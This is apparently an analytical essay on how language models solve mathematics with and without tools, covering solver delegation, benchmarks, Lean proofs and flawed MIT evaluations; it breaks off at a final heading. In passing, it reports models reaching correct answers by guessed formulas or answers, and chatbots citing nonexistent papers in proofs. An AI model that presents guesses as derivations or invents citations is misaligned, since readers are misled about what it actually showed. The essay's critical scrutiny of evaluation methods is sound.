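Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. One added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5, used as a judge, picked the new solutions over the ordinary tool-enabled ones in 52.7% of comparisons, but GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to its 24.6% without the tool.

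The other remedy was further training on pairs of solutions, one to imitate and one to avoid. GPT-4.1 made each bad solution by rewriting parts of the good one to rely on the program's output and skip some of the reasoning. After this training, accuracy was 27.6%, the miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and GPT-5 preferred the new solutions 58.2% of the time. But the step score fell with both remedies, from 85.9% to about 83%.

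The code and its results were the same in both solutions of each pair, so the training mainly taught GPT-4.1 to write a fuller explanation around its code. A fuller explanation may help a reader, but it is weak evidence that the model found its answers in a better way. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, or six problems in a thousand.

### Doubts about the comparison

Most of the average gain in accuracy came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, while the other five models gained only 1.3 points on average. These two are also the only models whose tool-enabled solutions GPT-5 preferred when judging the reasoning, narrowly for o4-mini and clearly for Claude. Claude ran code on 99.8% of the problems, more than any other model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavier use of the tool leads to weaker reasoning.

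The miss rate and the step score did worsen for both models, but neither measure is very reliable. A valid solution by a different route counts as missing many of the reference steps, as the researchers acknowledge, and even the tool-free solutions missed 46.2% of them. The step-scoring model gave its lowest marks to GPT-5, which had by far the most correct answers. There may also be a selection effect, because if each figure covers all the problems that a model answered correctly in that setting, the tool-enabled figures include harder problems that the model could solve only with the tool.

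GPT-5 chose the problems, judged the solutions and was one of the seven models tested. The researchers checked its choice of problems on a sample of 40. Both human annotators agreed that 76.2% of the problems it had classed as suitable were suitable, so some of the 1,000 test problems may be solvable with code alone, and for those using code is the sensible method.

What the problem asks for also matters. The king problem asks for a number, and in a contest that marks only the answer, a student who found 43 by any legitimate method would get full marks. GPT-5, however, was instructed to penalise unjustified leaps and unproven assumptions, as if it were marking proofs. The problem about six consecutive integers, by contrast, asks for all the sets, which implies that a solution should give some reason to believe there are no others.

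Some of the effect may not come from running code. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Python to Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. Its score on a set of competition problems fell from 66.0% to 58.0%, although it hardly used Python. The change in prompt alone seems to have disturbed its reasoning. In the study by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, models such as GPT-4.1-mini ran code much less often than Claude, so a similar disturbance could explain part of their lower win rates.

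### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated Fatahi Bayat and colleagues' experiment on models released in 2026, but Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied a similar problem in models without a code tool. They tested eleven models on hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and had other models judge whether each correct solution derived its answer or reached it by a shortcut such as a guess or a search. Even without an interpreter, the models used shortcuts for between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of their correct answers. In mathematics, 44% of the shortcuts were guessed formulas, 25% were guessed answers, and only 16% were numerical search or enumeration.

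People with doctorates in the relevant subjects labelled 300 solutions, and the automatic judges agreed with their labels about 75% of the time. In the GPT and Gemini families, each newer version took fewer shortcuts than the one before. The same was true of Claude Opus up to version 4.7, but version 4.8 took more shortcuts than 4.7.

Ren and colleagues define a shortcut by the part a search plays in the solution, so not every search counts as one. Testing candidates is legitimate if it is an accepted method for the problem and the check is conclusive. Going through every case is also legitimate if the solver shows that none is missing. By this standard, the search for numbers of the form a + b + ab is legitimate, but Gemini's search for six consecutive integers is not, because it has no proven bound.

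Their main example is harder to accept. The task is to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby numbers for primality and found six primes with the right product. This proves the answer is correct, because a number has only one factorisation into primes. Ren and colleagues call the method a shortcut because the model only verified that its candidate matched, but the method is valid, even if it may not be the one the problem's author intended.

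Code can also carry out part of a sound argument. Cheng and colleagues give the example of counting necklaces of 16 red and blue beads with no three neighbouring beads of the same colour. Two necklaces count as the same if one can be rotated or flipped into the other. Burnside's lemma, a standard result, gives the number of different necklaces as the average number of colourings that each of the 32 rotations and flips leaves unchanged.

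Qwen3-30B-Thinking applied the lemma in words and got 2420/32, or 75.625, which must be wrong because the number of necklaces is a whole number. It then ran a single program to check its work, but the code repeated its faulty assumptions and rounded the result down to 75. Cheng and colleagues had trained another version of the model to alternate between reasoning and code. That version used programs to count the unchanged colourings, 2,272 for the rotations and 544 for the flips, and got the correct answer, (2272 + 544)/32 = 88. It then confirmed this by listing all 2,206 permitted colourings and grouping the equivalent ones. Here the model chose the lemma and worked out how to apply it, and the interpreter did the counting.

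The researchers had another model classify the retrained model's successful solutions and found that they used code more often to explore small cases or search a large space than to do exact arithmetic. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, report that stronger models more often check intermediate results, abandon failed attempts and work backwards from the goal when they use code. Both findings suggest that better models don't simply leave more of the thinking to the code, though neither study tested whether the final arguments were complete.

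The newest evidence concerns which algorithms models choose. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study from November, models wrote programs to count structures in grids and other networks. One task was to count spanning trees, which are sets of links that connect every point without forming a loop. A square has four, because removing any one of its sides leaves a spanning tree. For larger networks, Kirchhoff's theorem gives the number as the determinant of a matrix. The matrix has the number of links at each point on its diagonal and −1 for every linked pair, with one row and the matching column removed. For the square, the determinant of

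```
 2 −1  0
−1  2 −1
 0 −1  2
```

is 4, as it should be. The models used this theorem at every size. To count matchings, which are sets of links that share no endpoints, they listed the possibilities on 3 × 3 grids but switched to dynamic programming, which builds up the total from stored partial counts, on grids of 5 × 6 and larger.

The main model got 93% of the answers right when it read the networks from diagrams and 96% when it received them as text. Only 6% of its programs imported a library with diagrams and 3% with text, so in most cases the algorithm was in the model's own code, and Davis's objection about SymPy does not apply. The models could have learned Kirchhoff's theorem from a textbook, and using it does not require knowing why it is true. But even with a computer, they mostly reserved plain enumeration for grids small enough for it, where it was as accurate as the cleverer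 methods.

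## What models can do without the solver

In the 2022 experiments, Codex turned questions into programs and SymPy did much of the algebra. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026) instead gives models problems that are already formulas, so only the algebra is left, which they can do themselves or get a program to do.

### One limit and its variants

The researchers started from 100 seed problems about integrals, differential equations, series, limits and hypergeometric functions (a large family of infinite series). They took 55 from existing university and olympiad collections and wrote the other 45. They altered the seeds to build a set of 35,368 problems, including the seeds. The table shows one seed (a limit as x approaches 0) and four of its 298 variants.

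| Change | Find the limit of | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (the seed) | (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) | e^(1/4) |
| Letters added | A · (2 tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²) | A · e^(C/4) |
| Numbers for the letters | 17 · (2 tan(91x/2)/(91x))^(57·3/(91x)²) | 17 · e^(57/4) |
| One large number | (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(838310·3/x²) | e^(838310/4) |
| An expression equal to 1 | (2 tan(x/2)/x)^((sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx))·3/x²) | e^(1/4) |

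The seed can be solved by hand in a few lines. When u is small, tan(u)/u is close to 1 + u²/3. Here u is x/2, so the bracket is about 1 + x²/12, which approaches e^(1/4) when raised to the power 3/x². In the version with letters, the bracket is about 1 + B²x²/12 and the exponent is 3C/(B²x²), so B cancels and the answer is A · e^(C/4). Someone who can solve the seed this way can also solve the other four.

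These problems therefore test whether a model can carry out a method and handle variants. The marking software checks only the final expression, so the problems don't test whether the model can justify its answer.

In the tool-free runs, the model was prompted not to use code and to assume it had no computer. In the tool-enabled runs, it was prompted to use Python. The table gives the share of all problems solved correctly by some of the models and by SymPy alone.

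| Solver | Tool-free | Tool-enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3% | not tested |
| o4-mini | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 16.8% | 35.3% |
| SymPy alone | not applicable | 39.2% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, scored about the same with and without code, given a margin of error of roughly 2.4 points on each score. Without code, it solved about twice as many problems as SymPy. Davis's complaint about Codex does not apply to these answers, because o4-mini did the algebra in its own text.

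In tests by Shalyt and colleagues, only GPT-4o, a model from 2024, gained a lot when the prompt asked for Python, and even then it scored slightly lower than SymPy did alone. GPT-4.1, a middling performer, did not gain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost nine points. These scores only partly support the researchers' conclusion that tools help weaker models and make no difference to advanced ones.

### What the fall in scores suggests

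SymPy solved all 100 seeds because the researchers chose only problems it could solve. The 100% is therefore not an estimate of how often SymPy can solve university mathematics, and altering the seeds could lower SymPy's score but not raise it.

Some of the alterations are hard for this kind of software. The researchers used ten expressions that always equal 1, and SymPy could not simplify two of them. One is sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax), which equals 1 because the logarithm is the inverse sinh of Ax. Wolfram Alpha returned a wrong answer for the limit with three letters.

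The models' average score fell from 74.6% on the seeds to 46.8% on the full set. Falls like this lead Shalyt and colleagues to doubt that most of the models understand the mathematics and to suspect that they rely on memorised patterns. However, SymPy's score fell further, and SymPy did not learn its methods from worked examples, so a lower score on altered problems can also mean that they require harder calculations.

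The models often did worse with numbers than with letters, although one can always replace the numbers with letters, solve the problem and put the numbers back. This points to slips in copying and handling long numbers more than to a missing method. Stronger evidence for the researchers' suspicion comes from a change that involves no arithmetic. When they replaced every added letter with 1, so that x became 1·x, the problem was mathematically the same as the seed, but scores still fell, so the models seem to depend on how a problem looks.

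The best models were much more robust, and Shalyt and colleagues suggest that there has been a shift between generations. All the models they tested date from 2024 and 2025.

### An integral that took both

One integral defeated GPT-4o and also SymPy, Mathematica and Wolfram Alpha. It appears to be a variant of a seed listed in *ASyMOB Algebraic Symbolic Mathematical Operations Benchmark*, the dataset's own page:

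∫ x(4 + 3x) / (2(1 + x + x⁴)√(1 + x)) dx = arctan(x²/√(1 + x)) + C

The substitution u = x²/√(1 + x) solves the seed. Its derivative is x(4 + 3x)/(2(1 + x)√(1 + x)), and 1 + u² is (1 + x + x⁴)/(1 + x). Dividing the derivative by 1 + u² gives the integrand, so the problem becomes ∫ du/(1 + u²), which is arctan u.

GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned a correct substitution, but its answer was still wrong. When the researchers then told it to simplify the integral by substitution before writing any code, it did so, and Mathematica solved the simplified integral. GPT-4o supplied the substitution but relied on the researchers' plan for combining it with the solver.

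Problems made only of formulas leave out the step at which GPT-4 often failed in 2023. *A set of 20 handcrafted problems* (Davis, 2025) tested o3 and o4-mini on new word problems at the level of a good second- or third-year college mathematics student. o4-mini scored about 83% with web search and 65% without it. Davis could not explain the difference because OpenAI had published almost nothing about what the web search option does. The test also did not cleanly isolate what the models can do without tools, since OpenAI had trained both to use Python.

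Davis, who calls himself a "notorious AI-skeptic", concluded that the best version had largely mastered mathematics at this level, though with gaps in its understanding. Several of the remaining errors came from misreading the question. In one problem, a satellite passes directly over a point at 40 degrees north, and the task is to find when it will next cross the plane containing that circle of latitude. None of the models recognized that the satellite, being far above the ground, crosses the plane at a different point from the one where it is overhead. Another problem is to find every x whose product with its own rounded-up value is from 32 to 50. o3 and o4-mini with web search gave only the positive solutions and missed those from −50/7 to −6.

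### Research problems with and without SageMath

In July 2026, Snopov and Magai made a similar comparison with newer models and harder questions in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*. They gave fifteen models 133 problems from mathematical papers. In the tool-free runs, the model answered directly. In the tool-enabled runs, it could make up to 15 tool calls per problem to look up documentation or run code in SageMath, a free computer algebra system that combines many specialised programs. The model received each result before its next step.

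All fifteen models did better with the tools, by 9.7 percentage points on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from solving 90 problems (67.7%) to 100 (75.2%), and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Max went from 56 (42.1%) to 93 (69.9%). With so few problems, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so the gain for GPT-5.5 would be weak evidence by itself. But all fifteen models are very unlikely to have improved by chance.

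GPT-5.5 solved nine tenths as many problems without the solver as with it, while Qwen solved only three fifths as many. The comparison probably understates what Qwen can do on its own, because it wrote fewer than 3,000 tokens per problem without tools and used 99 times as many with them. Some of its gain may have come from working longer. Snopov and Magai acknowledge that they cannot attribute the gains to SageMath alone, because the prompt, the documentation and the number of turns also changed.

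SageMath helped most in combinatorics, where the average score rose from 41% to 60%, and hardly at all with partial differential equations. Qwen's score on questions whose answer is a formula rose from 27% to 63%. GPT-5.5 already got about two thirds of these right without tools, and did about as well on questions whose answer is a number. The strongest model needed the least help manipulating symbols, as was also true of o4-mini on the integrals and limits.

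The models also used SageMath differently. GPT-5.5, Fugu-Ultra (a system that coordinates several models) and two versions of Claude Opus typically finished within three or four rounds, while DeepSeek-V3.2 used every round it was allowed on 90 of the 133 problems. According to Snopov and Magai, the strongest models mostly reach an answer by reasoning and then use SageMath to check it, while weaker ones search for the answer by computing. This would explain why removing SageMath hurt GPT-5.5's performance so little.

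The number of rounds is only indirect evidence for this, however, because some runs that look like long searches were long partly because the model's code kept failing. SageMath started afresh at each call, so code failed when it used variables defined in an earlier call. DeepSeek-V3.2's code raised 459 errors, compared with 31 for Claude Opus 4.7.

### A formula for a family of knots

Snopov and Magai's main case study shows that a strong model may also search by computing. GPT-5.5 had to find formulas for two numbers, called torsion orders, for a family of knots (closed loops in space) that depends on two whole numbers, p and k. Mathematicians derive the torsion orders from an algebraic object they attach to each knot.

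SageMath has no command for either number. It can compute a knot's Alexander polynomial, which is a simpler algebraic description, so GPT-5.5 began by having it do this for small values of p. For p = 3 and k = 1, the polynomial is

t⁸ − t⁷ + t⁵ − t⁴ + t³ − t + 1

The exponents are 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the gaps between them are 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1. GPT-5.5 used a known result about knots of this type to connect the largest gap with the first torsion order. The largest gaps for p from 2 to 6 were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it proposed the formula p − 1.

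For the second torsion order, GPT-5.5 arranged the gaps in a matrix and used SageMath to reduce it to a standard form. For p from 4 to 8, the results matched (p − 2)/2, rounded down. It got the same results with k = 2 and k = 3 for several values of p, so it concluded that neither number depends on k. It also had to fix its code after its first attempt to extract the gaps failed.

GPT-5.5 decided which intermediate objects to compute and what they meant for the question. This is a demanding kind of formulation, very different from asking SymPy for a derivative. But GPT-5.5 inferred the formulas from a few cases and did not prove them. They come from a 2024 paper by Himeno and Teragaito, so they may also have been in its training data.

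Snopov and Magai list several limits of their study. Their software sometimes fails to recognise that two formulas are equal, and for each model, between 23% and 44% of the answers counted as correct were rejected by the software but accepted by a panel of three language models. They therefore warn against reading much into small differences between models. They also used language models to prepare the problems, and they kept only problems that SageMath could help to explore and whose answers were numbers or formulas. That choice favours the solver and leaves out the proofs that make up most of a mathematician's work.

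### Proofs at the Olympiad

When the task is to prove something, a solver has no value to return. Joseph Howlett, a reporter interviewed in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), contrasts homework, where a teacher can check an answer against the right number, with research, where a mathematician tries to show that a statement is true or false.

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a competition for school students, but most of the marks are for the argument. It has six problems worth seven points each, so the 35 points that the OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems both scored in July 2025 are equivalent to full marks on five problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes the company's entrant as a general-purpose reasoning model.

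These results are evidence about how well models can carry out a method and, above all, justify an answer. The Codex experiments of 2022 did not test justification because they excluded proofs. The results are weaker evidence about research, because olympiad problems are new but their setters know that each one has a fairly short solution using methods a gifted student could know.

### The First Proof problems

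*First Proof* (2026) was an attempt to test models on questions from research. In February, eleven mathematicians published ten problems from their own work whose solutions they had not yet released. Most were lemmas, which are smaller results proved on the way to a larger one. The organisers posted encrypted solutions and revealed them a week later.

They describe this as a test of the last and best-defined stage of research, when mathematicians already know what they want to prove and which concepts to use. People had already formulated the problems, and the models had to find and justify an argument. In the word-problem experiments, by contrast, the model's main task was to formulate the problem.

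Before publishing the problems, the organisers tried them on publicly available chatbots, which solved two. OpenAI then claimed to have solved six with an internal model, though a mathematician soon found a flaw in one solution, and Google solved six, according to Scientific American. Outsiders could not see how much mathematicians had helped, so it is hard to say what the companies' systems did alone. OpenAI acknowledges that people chose the best of a few attempts for some problems.

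A benchmark that checked only final answers would have missed one of the failures. In Columbia News' *Could AI Supplant a Mathematician?* (2026), Columbia mathematician Andrew Blumberg describes the chatbots' attempts at an algebraic topology problem he contributed. The solution consists of a formula and its proof. The chatbots guessed the formula correctly, but their proofs followed the outline of an easier argument already in the literature and contained small errors. Several cited papers that do not exist.

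Some mathematicians were also unimpressed by the correct proofs. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, compared them to nineteenth-century mathematics, because the models combined existing tools at length where a mathematician today would often invent a concept that makes the proof easier. But when several mathematicians reviewed one proof from the online community that had taken up the challenge, they found it beautiful as well as correct.

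The organisers ran later rounds under stricter rules. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes a formal benchmark of four systems. The best got six or seven of ten new problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. In the October round, each system had one attempt of up to 24 hours, and two or three referees read each proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven of ten right and a system called ProofCouncil got nine, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

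Plotting these numbers as a single curve would be wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that both the problems and the scoring changed between the second and third rounds. In October, a wrong proof could lose marks, while a blank page scored zero. A system therefore also had to judge whether its own argument was sound, which is part of being able to justify an answer.

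### Asking for a check instead of an answer

Referees take a long time to read proofs. A model can instead write its proof in a formal language and have a proof assistant such as Lean check it. The proof assistant accepts the proof or reports where it fails. The model is still delegating work, but it must supply both a claim and an argument for it, whereas a solver takes a problem and returns the answer.

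The circle problem illustrates the difference. Given the curve x² + y² = 14x + 6y + 6, SymPy or SciPy can find that the largest value of 3x + 4y is 73. In Lean, the user has to know the number already:

```lean
theorem circle_bound (x y : ℝ) (h : x^2 + y^2 = 14*x + 6*y + 6) :
    3*x + 4*y ≤ 73 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 59/5), sq_nonneg (y - 47/5)]
```

The first two lines state the claim that 3x + 4y is at most 73 for every point on the curve. The last line is the argument. On the curve, 73 − 3x − 4y is always equal to

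(5/16) · [(x − 59/5)² + (y − 47/5)²]

Squares are never negative, so 3x + 4y cannot exceed 73. The two squares come from knowing that the maximum is at (59/5, 47/5).

Software that checks a proof can also do some of the solving. The command `nlinarith` searches for a way to combine the squares, which is a routine step that the user has left out. But the user still has to come up with the claim and the hints.

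Lean would also accept a proof that 3x + 4y is at most 74, which is true but does not answer the question. Lean can check whether an argument proves a given statement, but a person still has to decide whether the statement is the right one. For ten results that OpenAI announced in August, a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

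This difference matters to the dispute about credit. Davis objected in 2022 that SymPy carried out the steps, using methods that came from its programmers. When a model writes a proof for Lean, the model supplies all but the routine steps, and Lean has no method of its own for the problem. Lean's error messages can guide further attempts, much as the answer key guided the retries in the Codex experiments, but Lean can also check proofs of results that nobody knew, for which no answer key exists.

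### Problems that nobody had solved

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents a result of that kind. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. The textbook method checks, for every pair, whether the number that would cancel their sum is also in the list, which takes about n² steps. Nobody had lowered the exponent despite decades of work, and many researchers assumed that nobody could. Claude, Anthropic's model, found an algorithm that lowers it, and the published version takes about n^1.9992 steps.

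In practice, this saves almost nothing. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², before counting the extra work in each step. The result matters because researchers had assumed 3SUM was hard and used that to argue that many other problems were hard too.

Researchers had already shown that 3SUM could be converted into a matrix multiplication problem. The task is to compute about N²/√D selected entries of the product of an N×D matrix and a D×N matrix, where D is smaller than N. Each entry takes about D multiplications, so computing them one at a time takes about N²√D steps. A method that Coppersmith published in 1982 computes the entire product in about N² steps. Claude's algorithm modifies this method to skip operations that contribute only to unselected entries, which reduces the total to about N²/D^0.063 steps.

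Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches, starting from other matrix identities, without success. They simplified and strengthened Claude's algorithm, and Claude checked the paper's main results in Lean. Claude may have run programs during its search, but there was no library routine to call and no published solution to remember. The result is therefore strong evidence that Claude could find and justify a method, but weaker evidence that it could formulate a problem, because people had posed this one and had worked out the conversions that made one new algorithm sufficient.

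Other researchers could also learn from the result. By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had found a different fast algorithm for whole numbers and extended their approach to finding five, seven or any larger odd number of values that add up to zero. People, rather than a model, made this extension, which is a demanding form of coping with variants.

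The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge announced three days later, was less readable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Alpöge worked with Claude to find the proof and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code with a short explanatory note. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) recounts that, within a day, dozens of people had rebuilt it on their own machines and several independently written checkers had accepted it. The organisations behind Lean and its main library then certified both the statement and the proof.

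That check shows that the argument is complete, which is the strictest form of justification. It does not test whether Claude could explain the main ideas to a mathematician or adapt them to a related problem, and nobody can find this out by reading 17 million lines.

Models also write proofs that no software has checked. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. About half of the manuscripts were unverified at the time. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that within days OpenAI had withdrawn three because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

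## What a benchmark score can support

Most mathematics benchmarks measure only final-answer accuracy, whereas a referee checking a proof reads the whole argument. When a model delegates part of a problem to a solver, the benchmark score therefore doesn't separate the model's work from the solver's.

### One score and three unknowns

Suppose that a model formulates a problem correctly with probability f, that the solver then finds the right answer with probability s, and that a wrong formulation still leads to a matching answer with probability g. The expected final-answer accuracy is

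A = f·s + (1 − f)·g

If f is 0.8, s is 0.95 and g is 0.05, the score is 0.76 + 0.01, or 77%. With a weaker solver that succeeds only 60% of the time, the score falls to 0.48 + 0.01, or 49%, even though the same language model still formulates four out of five problems correctly.

Very different systems can also get the same score. If f is 0.95, s is 0.8 and g is 0.2, the score is again 77%, although this model makes only a quarter as many formulation mistakes.

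A score gives some information about formulation if the other two quantities have known limits. Rearranging the formula gives f = (A − g)/(s − g). For a score of 81%, if s is at least 0.9 and g is at most 0.1, then f is between 79% and 90%. But the formula doesn't measure whether the model could carry out the method itself, justify the answer or cope with a variant.

Lucky answers matter most when the model is weak and the options are few. On a question with four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time. If f is 0.3, s is 0.95 and g is 0.25, the score is 46%, and 38% of the correct answers come from wrong formulations. Numerical answers are harder to guess, but Codex still got the growing sphere problem right because two mistakes cancelled out.

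The formula makes two simplifications. It treats each formulation as simply right or wrong, but Codex's call to SymPy's differentiation routine gave the right formula and still would not satisfy a teacher who had asked for the definition. It also treats the solver's success as independent of the model. Mathematica could not solve one integral until GPT-4o made a substitution, so s depends partly on the model.

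### Retries guided by the answer key

Codex's score of 81% in the 2022 study by Drori and colleagues depends on up to five retries for each question it first got wrong.

Davis asked how the system detected that an attempt had failed. It could legitimately have retried whenever a program would not run, but then some programs would have run and printed wrong answers, and he saw no suggestion of that in the paper. He thought it much more likely that the system compared its answer with the key, which he called cheating "in the technical sense". He suspected sloppiness, not deliberate wrongdoing. If he was right, he wrote, the few-shot results needed at least "a very large asterisk".

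Drori and colleagues answer Davis's question in one sentence of their paper, though he did not think they had. They write, in both the June 2022 manuscript and the published version, that they add another example if the code "does not output the correct answer", a rule that only someone with the answer key can apply.

Repeated attempts could explain the whole gain even if Codex learned nothing from the examples. If each retry had a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, all five would fail with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, so the retries would correct 41% of the questions that Codex first got wrong. Codex first got 28.9% of the university questions wrong, so its score would rise by about 12 points. The actual rise was 10 points, which would require a chance of about 8% per retry.

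The retries were not really independent, however. Drori and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero, so that the same prompt would always give the same program. Each retry differed from the last only because the prompt contained one more example. Codex is also likely to fail again on a question it has already failed. If half the failed questions had a 20% chance of being solved on each retry and the other half had no chance, the average would still be 10%, but five retries would solve only 34% of all the failed questions.

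Some of the gain probably came from the examples, because a program for a similar question can show which function to call. To measure this, the researchers could have fixed the number of examples in advance and counted one attempt per question.

The 71.1% that Codex scored before any retries is safer to rely on, but it may have the same problem to some extent. The paper's description of its methods gives no rule for choosing which stock phrase the software added to a question. If the researchers chose the phrase after seeing which one worked, this score also depended on the answer key.

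In slides for a talk, Drori (2023) argues that asking a model a question without examples is like asking a person who has not studied the subject. This is a reasonable defence of putting solved problems in the prompt, but not of the retries, because nobody tells students during an exam which answers to reconsider. The 81% is less like an exam result than a score from a homework website that tells students when an answer is wrong and lets them try again.

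### Questions left out and answers let in

Davis objects to the claim that Codex answers "81% of university-level mathematics problems", because the test left out questions with images or proofs. He adds that much university mathematics lies beyond the introductory courses tested. If such questions with images or proofs made up 30% of a course and Codex got them all wrong, its score for the whole course would be 57%.

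Leaving out proofs also favours delegation. One question from MIT's course on mathematics for computer science is to find a whole number x from 0 to 112 for which 11x leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 113. A loop through the 113 candidates finds 72, since 11 × 72 = 792 = 7 × 113 + 1. A closely related theorem is that such an x still exists when 113 is replaced by any prime and 11 by any whole number not divisible by that prime. A loop can confirm any finite number of cases, but it cannot prove the theorem because there are infinitely many primes.

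Some general questions stayed in the test because their answers are numbers. One from Columbia's linear algebra course is to find the rank of the matrix vv′, where v is any non-zero vector and the entry in row i and column j is the product of v's ith and jth components. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns. Every column is a multiple of v, so the answer is 1. A program could get the mark by choosing one vector, computing the rank with NumPy and printing 1, without showing that the rank is 1 for every non-zero vector.

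Drori and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the program's output was "the correct solution". This rule is clear when the answer is a number, but not for the question about the cone, which begins "Describe the graph". The paper lists a three-dimensional plot as the solution, so the reference answer had the same form as the program's output.

They regard the variety of outputs as a strength and point out, correctly, that graphs take people a long time to draw. A student might well learn more from the plot than from a sentence. But a person has to work out the cone's shape before drawing it, so the plot is good evidence of understanding when it comes from a student and weak evidence when it comes from Codex.

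### The perfect score of 2023

On 15 June 2023, Drori posted a more ambitious study, *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models*, in which Zhang, Florin and colleagues (2023) collected 4,550 questions from 30 courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. They tested GPT-4 on 288 of them, none with images. It scored 90% without examples, 93% with them, 95% when also told to reason step by step, 97% after criticising its own answers, and 100% when the prompts also told it to answer as various experts.

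Three MIT seniors, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, read the paper the next day and soon began to doubt its data. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *GPT-4拿MIT满分遭质疑!爆火论文数据集漏洞百出,马库斯、LeCun震惊* (2023), reprints parts of the code they examined and describes what they found.

At least ten of the 288 questions, about 4%, were impossible to answer from the information given. One was a variation on "problem 2", which was missing, and another was a statement with no question in it. Nobody can answer such questions except by luck or with help, so a perfect score meant that either the prompts or the grading was flawed. Another 14 questions were exact or nearly exact duplicates.

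The students found faults in both. The worked examples in the prompts came from the same collection as the test questions. Many were almost identical to the test question, and each came with its solution. The students compared GPT-4 to "a student who was fed the answers to a test". They measured the overlap by dividing the length of the longest run of characters that an example shared with the test question by the length of the shorter text.

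The code also mistakenly supplied a question followed by an expert's name to the function for prompts without examples, which took them in the opposite order. The prompt therefore identified GPT-4 as the exam question and gave the expert's name as the question to answer.

The marking loop resembled the retries of 2022 but allowed many more attempts, up to 15 per question. For each of three experts, the code tried up to three prompts, then up to two rounds of criticism. GPT-4 compared every answer with the official solution, and the code tried again whenever GPT-4 marked the answer wrong. One of the follow-up prompts requested feedback on "the following incorrect answer", which revealed to the model that the answer had been marked wrong.

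About 16% of the test questions were multiple choice. With four options, one random guess has a 25% chance of being right, while fifteen independent guesses have a 98.7% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁵) of including the right answer. GPT-4's attempts were not independent guesses, but the students were right that repeated attempts made such questions nearly worthless.

Using GPT-4 as the grader made this worse. If a grader wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers and the system retries until one passes, 15 bad answers have a 54% chance of including at least one that the grader accepts, assuming its errors are independent. This may be why some of the impossible questions were marked correct.

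The students also ran GPT-4 again without examples. AIM's *The Rise of Lame LLM Papers* gives an early result of 62.5%, against the paper's 90%. Later, with 96 answers graded, Chowdhuri and colleagues reported that about 58% were correct and about 32% incorrect, with the rest invalid or mostly correct. They warned that they had not finished or double-checked the grading, some of which was done by outside volunteers with doctoral-level expertise. The margin of error for a sample of 96 is about ten points, much too small to explain the gap between 58% and 90%.

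On 24 June, Armando Solar-Lezama, Tonio Buonassisi and Yoon Kim, three MIT professors among the paper's 15 authors, published a statement saying that Drori had posted the paper without the consent of many co-authors, although he knew of problems that needed correcting (Wccftech, 2023). They ended, "And no, GPT-4 cannot get an MIT degree." The students had been more careful, criticising the paper's methods without claiming that language models could not pass MIT's courses (新智元).

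Drori withdrew the paper the same day. The withdrawal notice gives only one reason, a lack of permission to release the data or the model trained on it, and does not mention the grading. Solar-Lezama blamed "sloppy methodology", while Drori maintained that all the authors "took active part in preparing and editing the paper". *Here’s some academic advice for you* (2024) quotes both remarks from an article in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*.

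### A flawless test of a system that delegates

The faults of the 2023 paper are unrelated to solvers. GPT-4 wrote its answers as text, and none of the methods that Zhang and colleagues list in their results includes running code. Leaked solutions, repeated attempts and a lenient grader can raise any system's score, whether or not it delegates work to a solver.

Correcting such faults would not settle the dispute about delegation either. Suppose someone repeated the Codex experiment with one attempt per question, no exclusions and independent graders, and the system still scored 81%. Codex would still have called SymPy to find the derivative, and Davis would still credit SymPy with the calculus.

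A badly run test is not evidence that a model lacks understanding, either, so it should change readers' views little. Davis's comment on the 2023 affair was about a different gap, the one between finding the right formulas and "deep understanding", which he says "may well take considerably longer" (quoted in iSchools' *AI Claim Debunked*, 2023, a summary of the *Chronicle* article).

### Scores with and without tools

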